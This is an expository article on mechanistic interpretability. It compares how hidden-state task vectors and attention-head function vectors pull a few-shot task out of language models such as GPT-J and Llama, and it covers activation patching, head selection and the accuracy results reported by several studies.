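# Function vectors and hidden-state task vectors: two ways to extract a few-shot task from a language model

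## Few-shot prompts, hidden states and attention heads

Given the text "arrive:depart, small:big, common:", a capable language model will very likely continue with "rare". The model has to infer the unstated rule, "give the opposite", from two pairs of words and apply it to a third word. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). The example pairs are demonstrations, the new word at the end is the query, and a prompt with several demonstrations followed by a query is a few-shot prompt.

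Experiments by Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, suggest that for simple tasks the model forms a separate representation of the rule, such as "antonym". They took a single vector (a list of numbers) from the model's intermediate calculations on a few-shot prompt and put it into a run on a prompt with no demonstrations, and the model mostly performed the task. They point out that the model could in principle work without such a representation, because its output could be any function of the demonstrations and the query taken together. For example, a nearest-neighbour method compares the query with each stored example and never represents the rule separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect from a vector built in another way.

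The two groups worked independently, and both papers appeared in October 2023. Both papers also discuss a 2023 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Hendel and colleagues describe as concurrent work on a similar phenomenon.

For their vector, Hendel and colleagues take the model's whole hidden state at one layer, then overwrite another hidden state with it. Todd and colleagues instead sum the average outputs of a few attention heads and add the result to a hidden state. The difference matters because of how a transformer, the type of network in all of these experiments, builds up its hidden states.

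### The hidden state as a running sum

A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, and the updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Both groups used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

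After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the antonym prompt, the last token is the colon after "common". Information the model extracts from "arrive:depart" and "small:big" can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the colon's hidden state by the final layer.

Within a layer, two kinds of component change the hidden states. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information from one token to another, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call their fundamental action. At the colon, a single head works roughly as follows:

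1. It computes a "value" vector from the hidden state of each token up to and including the colon.
2. It combines these value vectors into one, giving each token a weight that depends on how its hidden state matches the colon's.
3. It multiplies the combined vector by an output matrix, which yields a vector as long as the hidden state.

The vector from step 3 is the head output. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, or 448 in all. Only heads carry information from the demonstrations to the colon, so Todd and colleagues search for the task in the heads and not in the MLPs.

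The model then adds everything up. For the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, Todd and colleagues give a rule that amounts to

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \big(a_{\ell 1} + a_{\ell 2} + \cdots + a_{\ell J}\big) + m_\ell$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ out of $J$ heads. In words, each component computes a vector and adds it to a running sum. If one applies the rule to every layer in turn, the hidden state after the last layer $L$ comes out as

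$$\mathbf{h}_L = \mathbf{h}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a_{\ell 1} + \cdots + a_{\ell J} + m_\ell\big)$$

with $\mathbf{h}_0$ the embedding. For GPT-J that is one embedding, 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs, 477 vectors in one total. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. A layer has no separate operation for erasing what earlier layers put there. It can only cancel an earlier contribution by adding something close to its negative.

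The usual description of attention hides the fact that heads contribute separately. The original transformer design joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end, $r_1, \dots, r_J$, and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and note that the result is the same:

$$\left[W_1\; W_2 \cdots W_J\right]\begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \\ r_J \end{bmatrix} = W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + \cdots + W_J r_J$$

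Each term on the right is one head's output. This decomposition makes function vectors possible, because one can average a head's output over many prompts, sum the averages for several heads, and get a vector of the right length to add to a hidden state.

The two groups extract the task from different quantities. One uses a hidden state from the middle of the network, which is the sum of everything that components have added so far, including information about the query and the last token itself. The other uses the outputs of attention heads, each of which is a single term in that sum.

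Adding a vector at layer 9 does not simply shift the hidden state at layer 28 by that vector, because every MLP and head in between computes a non-linear function of the altered hidden state. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short undated note, makes this point against researchers who cite the architecture to justify adding vectors to hidden states. Experiments have to test whether such an addition does anything useful, since the sum formula does not guarantee either outcome.

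### Activation patching

If a classifier can tell antonym prompts from translation prompts from hidden states alone, that is a correlational finding. It shows that the hidden states differ between the tasks, but the model might not use that difference to produce its answer. A causal finding requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the model and checks whether the output changes.

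The standard intervention is activation patching, where an activation is any vector that the model computes on the way to its output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
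3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation carried something that matters for the answer. The size of the effect is the probability of "Paris" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones matter. Todd and colleagues use a version of this method to pick their attention heads, measuring the change in probability. Zhang and Nanda prefer to compare the model's raw scores for the two candidate answers, partly because probabilities can hide components that lower the correct answer's score. This drawback probably matters less when searching for heads that raise it.

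Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Testing whether it is necessary requires the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads both carry the task, and either is enough on its own. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the correct answer back, but corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. The headline results in the function-vector and task-vector papers show sufficiency. A vector taken from prompts that demonstrate the task is inserted into a prompt that does not, and the model then gives the correct answer.

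Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patched activation from, say, layer 14 of a clean run already includes the effects of clean activations in all earlier layers. If patching it restores the answer, the needed information was present at that point, but a component several layers earlier may have put it there. This applies especially to a whole hidden state, which is a sum over all the layers before it.

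Finally, the result depends on the pair of prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can pick out components that deal with the landmark's identity, but not those that deal with the language, since both prompts are in English. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark for another one with adding random noise to its embedding, and measured the effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect was two to five times larger with noise than with the swap. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

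### Zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

For a task vector or a function vector, the model must be unable to work out the task from the "corrupted" prompt. The two papers use two main kinds of corrupted prompt, and both keep the query.

| Prompt | Example | What remains of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | arrive:depart, small:big, common: | Everything |
| Shuffled-label | arrive:big, small:depart, common: | Format and kind of output, but not the pairing |
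| Zero-shot | common: | Almost nothing |

A zero-shot prompt contains the query and no demonstrations. The model might follow "common:" with a definition, a synonym or a French translation. If it produces the antonym "rare" after the experimenter inserts a vector, the vector supplied the task, because the prompt doesn't specify one. Hendel and colleagues give the model just the query and an arrow, as in "happy →". Todd and colleagues put the query after "Q:" and leave a blank after "A:".

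This inference is weaker when the model already scores well without the vector, as it does on some tasks. In the Hendel experiments, GPT-J with no demonstrations turned lowercase letters into capitals 0% of the time, but it gave the right antonym 43% of the time. LLaMA 30B, a larger model from Meta, scored 96% without demonstrations on returning the first item in a list, so a high score with a vector on that task shows very little. Averaged over all 18 tasks, the models scored only 10 to 20% without demonstrations, which leaves plenty of room for a vector to improve the score.

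In a shuffled-label prompt, the demonstrations keep their inputs and outputs, but the pairs no longer match. Todd and colleagues use prompts with ten such pairs. Shuffling preserves the words and layout, so it mainly removes the relation between input and output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of narrow contrast for finding out what a component does, so shuffled prompts are a good test of whether a vector carries the relation itself.

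A list of countries paired with the wrong capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital city, and a model that has learned geography can guess which one. Min, Lyu, Holtzman and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models benefited mostly from seeing the set of possible labels, the sort of input text to expect, and the overall format.

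The unaided scores in the Todd paper are consistent with this. Over six tasks, including antonyms, country capitals and translation into French, GPT-J averaged 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts and 5.5% on zero-shot prompts. Llama 2 70B, a later and much larger Meta model, averaged 52.3% and 8.2%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so the score with intact demonstrations is 100% by construction, and the whole shortfall comes from shuffling the labels or removing the demonstrations.

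The two tests therefore require a vector to supply different amounts of information. On a shuffled-label prompt, it can succeed by supplying the relation, since the demonstrations still show the format and output type, but on a zero-shot prompt it has to supply nearly all of this information. A vector could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

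### The older meaning of "task vector"

Hendel and colleagues did not invent the term "task vector", and they acknowledge in a footnote that they are overloading it. Ilharco, Ribeiro, Wortsman and colleagues had introduced it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a difference between two sets of weights. They take a pre-trained model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, train it further on a task $t$ to get the weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}^t$, and subtract:

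$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Adding $\tau_t$ to the pre-trained weights gives back the model trained on the task. Adding the vectors for several tasks gives a model that can do all of them, sometimes better than models trained on one task each.

The older kind of task vector, which is added to a model's weights, is different from the vectors in the Hendel and Todd papers. For a model the size of GPT-J, it would have about 6 billion entries, one for each weight, while a hidden state has 4,096. Making one requires extra training, and adding it changes the model for every input until someone subtracts it. A hidden-state task vector comes from an ordinary run on a few-shot prompt and affects only the run into which the experimenter inserts it. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still uses the term in the older sense, so a search for "task vectors" returns papers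 on both kinds, which share a motivation but few methods.

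## Extracting a task vector from one layer's hidden state

In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm turns a set of examples into a list of numbers and then no longer needs the examples. For instance, a linear classifier sorts an input $x$ by computing $h(x;\theta) = \theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a list of coefficients that training picks to best fit the examples. The functions one can get by varying $\theta$ form the classifier's hypothesis class.

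In-context learning need not work this way. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the output of the transformer $T$ on the two together. Hendel and colleagues put their claim, that on simple tasks the model does condense $S$ first, as an equation:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here the learning step $\mathcal{A}$ maps the demonstrations to a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ without using the query. The application step $f$ computes the answer from $\theta$ and the query alone. The same network performs both steps. In the version Hendel and colleagues test, the first $L$ layers compute $\mathcal{A}$ at the final arrow of the prompt, and the remaining layers compute $f$ once the arrow's hidden state is $\theta$. The hypothesis class then contains one function for every possible hidden state at layer $L$.

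### One prompt, step by step

Their running example asks for the colour of a food. The demonstrations are "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", the query is "Corn", and the right answer is "Yellow". Take LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and suppose that $L$ is 14. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Put a different query, "Plum", after the demonstrations and run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
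2. Save the last arrow's hidden state after layer 14. This is the task vector $\theta$. Throw away the rest of the run, including the model's answer about the plum.
3. Start a new run on the zero-shot prompt "Corn →" and let the first 14 layers finish as usual.
4. Overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$, and leave the hidden state of "Corn" alone.
5. Let layers 15 to 32 run as usual and look at the model's prediction for the next token. If $\theta$ carries the task, the prediction is "Yellow".

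Step 4 discards everything the first 14 layers computed at the arrow in the short prompt. "Corn" also comes before the arrow and cannot attend to it, so the last token of that prompt could be anything, as Hendel and colleagues note. The vector contains nothing about corn, so attention heads in layers 15 to 32 have to bring information about it from the "Corn" token. This information may have to compete with traces of "Plum" in $\theta$.

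This explains why the choice of $L$ matters. If $L$ is too small, the arrow has not yet collected enough information from the demonstrations. If it is too large, the saved state may already encode "Purple", and the model will give the plum's colour for the corn. Hendel and colleagues treat $L$ as a free parameter. They run the procedure for different layers and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, which is a set of labelled queries separate from the test queries:

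$$L^{*} = \arg\max_{L}\ \mathrm{accuracy}(L)$$

The best layer turned out to be an intermediate one in all their models.

Other groups have kept this selection rule but changed the details. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a study of prompts that mix several tasks, uses 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each to extract the vector for a task, and measures each layer's accuracy on 100 queries. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, choose the layer separately for each task with 32 labelled examples. The method therefore needs more labelled data than the prompt contains. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get a usable vector from two or three examples, though it hardly matters for studying how the model works.

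Some later work uses "task vector" for a different operation. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) average the difference between hidden states with and without task information, then rescale the average and add it instead of overwriting a hidden state.

### Why the dummy query and the short prompt are both needed

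If $\theta$ came from the original prompt, which ends in "Corn →", it might contain a partly computed "Yellow", because the first $L$ layers at the arrow can attend to "Corn". Inserting it would then produce the right answer even if the model had never represented the rule. A vector from the "Plum" prompt can't contain the answer for corn in this way.

Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the query out of $\theta$ by blocking attention to it, but this performed poorly. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that the model was never trained on an arrow with no accessible input before it, so blocking attention produces unusual hidden states. With a dummy query, the extraction prompt remains an ordinary few-shot prompt.

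The dummy query makes $\theta$ independent of the test query, but $\theta$ still depends on the dummy query. The procedure computes $\mathcal{A}(S, x')$, where $x'$ is "Plum", so how much the choice of $x'$ matters needs to be tested.

The short prompt prevents the opposite leak. If the second run still contained the demonstrations, layers 15 to 32 could attend to them directly, and we could learn nothing about $\theta$ from a correct answer. The hidden state of "Corn" could also carry information about the task to the arrow, because "Corn" comes after the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt. Running the model on "Corn →" alone prevents both. Apart from the tokens' positions, this is equivalent to blocking attention to $S$.

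This is a test of sufficiency, so it can't rule out that the later layers use the demonstrations in an ordinary few-shot run. Hendel and colleagues checked this by inserting one task's vector into a prompt that demonstrates another task, and the model mostly performed the inserted vector's task.

### How much accuracy the vector preserves

The test covered 18 tasks. Six are algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item in a list. Four translate single words between English and French or Spanish, four are linguistic (plurals, antonyms and two verb forms), and four require knowing facts, such as a country's capital or a person's native language. Every answer is a single token. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

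For each model and task, Hendel and colleagues compared accuracy on the full few-shot prompt, on the zero-shot prompt with $\theta$ inserted, and on the zero-shot prompt alone. Across all the models, inserting $\theta$ preserved around 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10 to 20% accuracy on the zero-shot prompt alone.

Other researchers later tested the method. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 13B on similar tasks, plus a group of two-way tasks, such as capitalising lowercase letters and lowercasing capitals. Kwon and colleagues used eight text classification benchmarks, with labels such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The table gives average accuracies in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from these averages.

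| Study and model | Zero-shot | With task vector | Few-shot | Share of few-shot accuracy kept | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 13 | 76 | 84 | 91 | 89 |
| Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B | 15 | 79 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 13B | 10 | 72 | 82 | 89 | 87 |
| Kwon and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | 59 | 69 | 83 | 84 | 43 |
| Kwon and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 71 | 83 | 86 | 38 |
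| Kwon and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 70 | 76 | 86 | 88 | 36 |

(The few-shot figure for the Dong study comes from prompts with four demonstrations, while the vector comes from prompts with ten.)

The original paper mainly reports the share of few-shot accuracy that the vector keeps, which barely changes from row to row. This share is a poor measure when the model already does well zero-shot. In text classification, the model chooses among a few labels, so it scores about 60 or 70% without a vector. The vector closes only about two fifths of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy there, compared with about nine tenths on the original 18 tasks. The original result looks solid for short word-to-word mappings but seems to hold much less well for classifying sentences.

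Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations, but only 26% with the vector. LLaMA 7B capitalised letters with 100% accuracy from demonstrations and 60% with the vector. The same model was slightly better at giving the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (94%) than with demonstrations (88%).

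A score above the few-shot score is a reminder that the equation $T([S,x]) = f(x;\mathcal{A}(S))$ is only an approximation. If it held exactly, the two runs would agree on every query, including the ones the model gets wrong. Comparing accuracies can't establish this, since two runs can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Kwon and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the average divergence between the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels in the two runs:

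$$d = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. In tests of four extraction methods, including the Hendel procedure, on four of the benchmarks, vectors with a smaller $d$ tended to give higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable but rough proxy for agreement between the two runs.

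### Whether the vector depends on the particular examples

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should stay nearly the same when the demonstrations and dummy query change but the task does not. Hendel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B by extracting 50 vectors for each task, varying both $S$ and $x'$. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional vectors on a plane while mostly keeping close neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same category tended to lie near each other.

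t-SNE plots can exaggerate how cleanly groups separate, so the distances between the original vectors are better evidence. These distances also show grouping by task, since vectors for the same task are closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

Vocabulary can't fully explain the clusters, although it could be enough to group the vectors from prompts about capitals, which are full of country names. "Next letter" and "previous letter" use the same alphabet for inputs and outputs, and their vectors still form separate clusters. The test doesn't show how much of the remaining variation comes from the dummy query and how much from the demonstrations, since both changed at once.

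Two vectors can also be close together and still differ in how well they work. Kwon and colleagues give some idea of how much accuracy can vary, because they repeated each extraction with five sets of demonstrations. With Qwen3 8B, the vectors' accuracy varied by only ±0.2 points on one set of film reviews, but by ±7.9 points on a benchmark of sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. Ordinary few-shot prompts varied by ±4.8 points on the second benchmark, so much of the variation there probably comes from the choice of demonstrations itself.

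### Longer answers and harder tasks

Hendel and colleagues studied relatively simple tasks with single-token answers. They acknowledge that more complex cases, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector, and later experiments suggest this caution was justified.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built 3,096 tasks from a dataset of written instructions and applied the same overwriting procedure to Llama 3 8B, using another language model to grade the answers. Some tasks transferred well. For example, with the vector, the model correctly turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But when the task was to label each word's part of speech, the model repeated the sentence, although it succeeded when given demonstrations.

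Tikhonov and colleagues then tested a task whose answer had several parts. The model had to read a description of a car and output its colour, city and model name in a fixed format. Inserting a single vector at the arrow left the average probability of the correct colour at 2%, the same as with no vector. They next took a separate hidden state from each relevant position in a demonstration's answer, such as the punctuation just before the colour, and inserted it at the matching position in the new answer. This raised the probability to 61%, even though the demonstration described a different car. They interpret this to mean that the model represents each part of the task close to where that part is used, so the arrow never holds the whole task. These results come from one model and one artificial format, but they identify a specific way the assumption that one vector holds the whole task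 can fail.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed vectors with few-shot prompting on four newer models. The vectors recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on word-level tasks and simple ones such as capitalisation, but failed on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, where the output depends on details of the input.

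### How the model forms the vector

Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model computes $\theta$ from the demonstrations or how the later layers use it. Researchers have found partial answers in much smaller networks. For example, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that in a small transformer trained to predict sequences, one attention layer writes a task vector and the MLP after it makes the prediction from that vector. The experiments test this by swapping the attention layer's output between sequences.

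Dong and colleagues conjecture more generally that the vector acts like a single demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers trained on regression problems. They also found a matching pattern in Llama, where the final arrow draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations at layer 12, one layer before the best layer for inserting the vector (layer 13). Later demonstrations influenced the vector more than earlier ones, as their theory predicts.

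If the conjecture is right, a task vector should work about as well as a prompt with one demonstration. Dong and colleagues found this on knowledge tasks in Llama 13B, where the vector scored 68.8% and one demonstration scored 69.5%. On linguistic tasks, however, the vector scored 85.2% and one demonstration 56.2%. For the conjecture to explain that gap, a blend of ten demonstrations would have to be a far better example than a typical real one. This is possible if averaging cancels out the details of individual words, but their experiments don't test this directly.

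## Building a function vector from selected attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a vector much like the one in the Hendel paper. They averaged the last token's hidden state at one layer over many few-shot antonym prompts, then added this layer average to the last token's hidden state in a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But many of the components that contribute to a hidden state probably have little to do with the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. A vector built from only those heads' outputs worked better.

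Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on 100 few-shot prompts for each task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Insert these averages into runs on shuffled-label prompts, one head at a time, and measure how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer.
3. Average the rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.
4. Add up the kept heads' average outputs for one task. The total is that task's function vector.
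5. In a new prompt, add the function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model.

### Scoring one head at a time

Each prompt in step 1 has ten demonstrations and a query. Todd and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly, since they want to study in-context learning where it succeeds. Write $P_t$ for the set of prompts for task $t$, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. The head's average output for the task is

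$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

For GPT-J, this gives 448 averages for each task.

Averaging serves a similar purpose to the dummy query in the Hendel procedure. The 100 prompts end in different queries, so the parts of a head's output that are specific to one query mostly cancel out. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes the rule but also the layout and the kind of word that could be an answer.

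In step 2, the experimenter identifies which of the 448 heads matter. On a poster about the work, Todd and colleagues illustrate this with the shuffled-label prompt "bright:fragile, lost:narrow, fast:", where the right answer is "slow". The demonstrations don't show antonyms, so the model should give "slow" a fairly low probability. The experimenter then reruns the prompt, replacing one head's output at the final colon with that head's average from intact antonym prompts. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the replacement is an average over 100 runs instead of an activation from a single clean run.

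The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head on this prompt is the change in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled-label prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives $y$. The symbol $:=$ marks the replacement. If "slow" has a probability of 0.10 in the normal run and 0.15 in the patched run, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.05.

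One prompt says little about a head, so Todd and colleagues repeat the measurement on 25 shuffled-label prompts for each task, and average first over the prompts and then over all $T$ tasks. The result is the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})\right)$$

Here $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled-label prompt for task $t$.

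As a made-up example, a head whose effects average 0.08 on antonyms, 0.05 on translation and 0.02 on capital cities has an AIE of 0.05 over the three tasks. The strongest head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053 over 18 tasks, so on its own it raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points. The top scores are lower in larger models, at about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Those models have more heads and may spread the same work over more of them.

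Using shuffled-label prompts affects which heads score well. Shuffling preserves the layout and the kind of answer, so a head that deals only with these probably produces much the same output as on an intact prompt. Replacing that output with the head's average over intact prompts then changes little, and the head scores near zero. This helps find heads that carry the relation between inputs and outputs, but it could leave out heads that would help on a zero-shot prompt.

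Patching one head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination. If later layers depend on the outputs of two heads together, restoring either one alone may have no effect, and both heads will then look unimportant.

Tasks also differ in how much they can contribute to the average. The effect on a prompt cannot exceed $1 - f(\tilde{p})[y]$, so no head can have a large effect on a task where the model already gives the correct answer a high probability with shuffled labels.

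### From the ranking to a vector

Todd and colleagues rank the heads once for each model, using all the tasks together. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task $t$, so the antonym vector and the English–French vector differ only because the heads in $\mathcal{A}$ have different average outputs on antonym prompts and translation prompts.

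Using one set of heads for every task makes sense only if the same heads matter for most tasks. Todd and colleagues broke down the effects in GPT-J by task and found that the heads with large effects were fairly consistent. They ranked the heads using only "abstractive" tasks, where the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, and only those on which the model beat a baseline of always giving the most common label. Vectors from the same heads also helped on "extractive" tasks, such as picking out the name of a person in a sentence, which is some evidence that these heads matter beyond the tasks used to rank them.

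To decide how many heads to keep, Todd and colleagues built vectors from different numbers of heads in GPT-J and tested them on zero-shot prompts. For most of the 18 tasks, accuracy began to level off at around ten heads, though some tasks kept improving with more. For the larger models, they scaled the number up roughly in line with the total number of heads instead of choosing it from scratch.

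| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Heads in the vector | Share of heads | Layer where the vector is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 26 |

The last step is a single addition at the last token of the new prompt:

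$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v_t$$

The model then runs its remaining layers on $\mathbf{h}'_\ell$ as usual. Todd and colleagues add the vector at about a third of the model's depth because this worked well in practice. The layer $L$ in the Hendel procedure is also chosen empirically, but Todd and colleagues use one layer per model for their main results instead of searching for the best layer for each task.

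### The cost of the ranking

Each effect needs its own patched run, so ranking the heads of GPT-J takes

$$448 \text{ heads} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 25 \text{ prompts} = 201{,}600 \text{ patched runs}$$

The other runs add little to this. Computing the head averages takes 100 runs per task, or 1,800 in all, and the shuffled-label prompts need 450 runs without a patch. Getting a hidden state takes only one run on one prompt, though Hendel and colleagues also need labelled queries and further runs to choose the layer.

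The number of runs grows with the number of heads. With the same 18 tasks and 25 prompts, Llama 2 70B would need about 2.3 million patched runs, each taking far more compute than a run of GPT-J. But the heads only have to be ranked once for each model. After that, a function vector for a new task needs only the 100 runs for the averages.

### What the selected heads attend to

The ten heads in GPT-J lie mostly in the early-middle layers. From the last token of a few-shot prompt, they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "big" in "small:big". Todd and colleagues saw this pattern on all six of their main tasks.

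Attention to the example outputs resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. From the second "Ada", an induction head attends to "Lovelace", the token that followed the first "Ada", and makes the model more likely to repeat it. In a few-shot prompt, every example output follows "A:", and the prompt also ends in "A:". An induction head would therefore attend to the example outputs regardless of the task.

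To separate the two explanations, Todd and colleagues measured each head's prefix-matching score. They gave GPT-J repeating sequences of random tokens, of the form $[A, B, \dots, A]$, and recorded each head's attention from the second $A$ to $B$. Random tokens contain no task, so a high score indicates an induction head.

Only three of the ten heads had high prefix-matching scores, one in layer 12 (0.56), one in layer 8 (0.49) and one in layer 24 (0.31). Several of the others attended to outputs in few-shot prompts but didn't show the induction pattern on random tokens. GPT-J also has heads that score high but have little effect on the tasks. Induction heads therefore seem to contribute to function vectors but can't fully explain them.

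Copying alone wouldn't solve most of these tasks. A head that copied "big" or "depart" would give the wrong answer for "common". But attention weights show only where a head reads from, and the hidden state of "big" can contain more than the word itself. Since "big" comes after "small", attention can add information from "small" to the hidden state of "big", which by the middle layers may include how the two words are related. The selected heads could then collect this information from several demonstrations at once.

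### Adding each head's output at its own layer

The function vector sums the outputs of attention heads at different depths. GPT-J's top ten heads include some in layers 8, 12 and 24, but Todd and colleagues add the total at layer 9. Layers between 9 and 24 therefore receive output from the layer 24 head, which they would not in an ordinary run.

They justify this by arguing that all layers add to the same running sum, and they cite earlier evidence that swapping neighbouring layers has little effect. This argument is reasonable for moving an output from layer 8 to layer 9, but much weaker for moving one from layer 24 to layer 9.

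So they also tested a version that leaves every output at its own depth. At each layer $k$ that contains selected heads, they add only the averages from those heads:

$$\mathbf{h}'_k = \mathbf{h}_k + \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A},\ \ell = k} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

On GPT-J, this worked about as well as the ordinary function vector at its best layer. With zero-shot prompts, it did worse on translation into French and better on the past tense. With shuffled-label prompts, it matched the function vector on all six tasks. So moving the outputs to one layer seems to do little harm, at least in this model. The single-layer version also lets researchers compare layers, and Todd and colleagues found that the vector loses its effect about two thirds of the way through the network.

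Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, found a larger benefit from keeping the heads' outputs separate. They extracted the task from an instruction instead of demonstrations, as in "Find the antonym. Q: old A:", and tested more than 40 tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Their distributed function vector puts the average output of each of 20 heads back in that head's original place. In all three models, this gave higher average zero-shot accuracy than adding the sum of the outputs at a single layer, by up to 15.6 percentage points. They used the best single layer they found for each model, so a poor choice of layer can't easily explain the gap.

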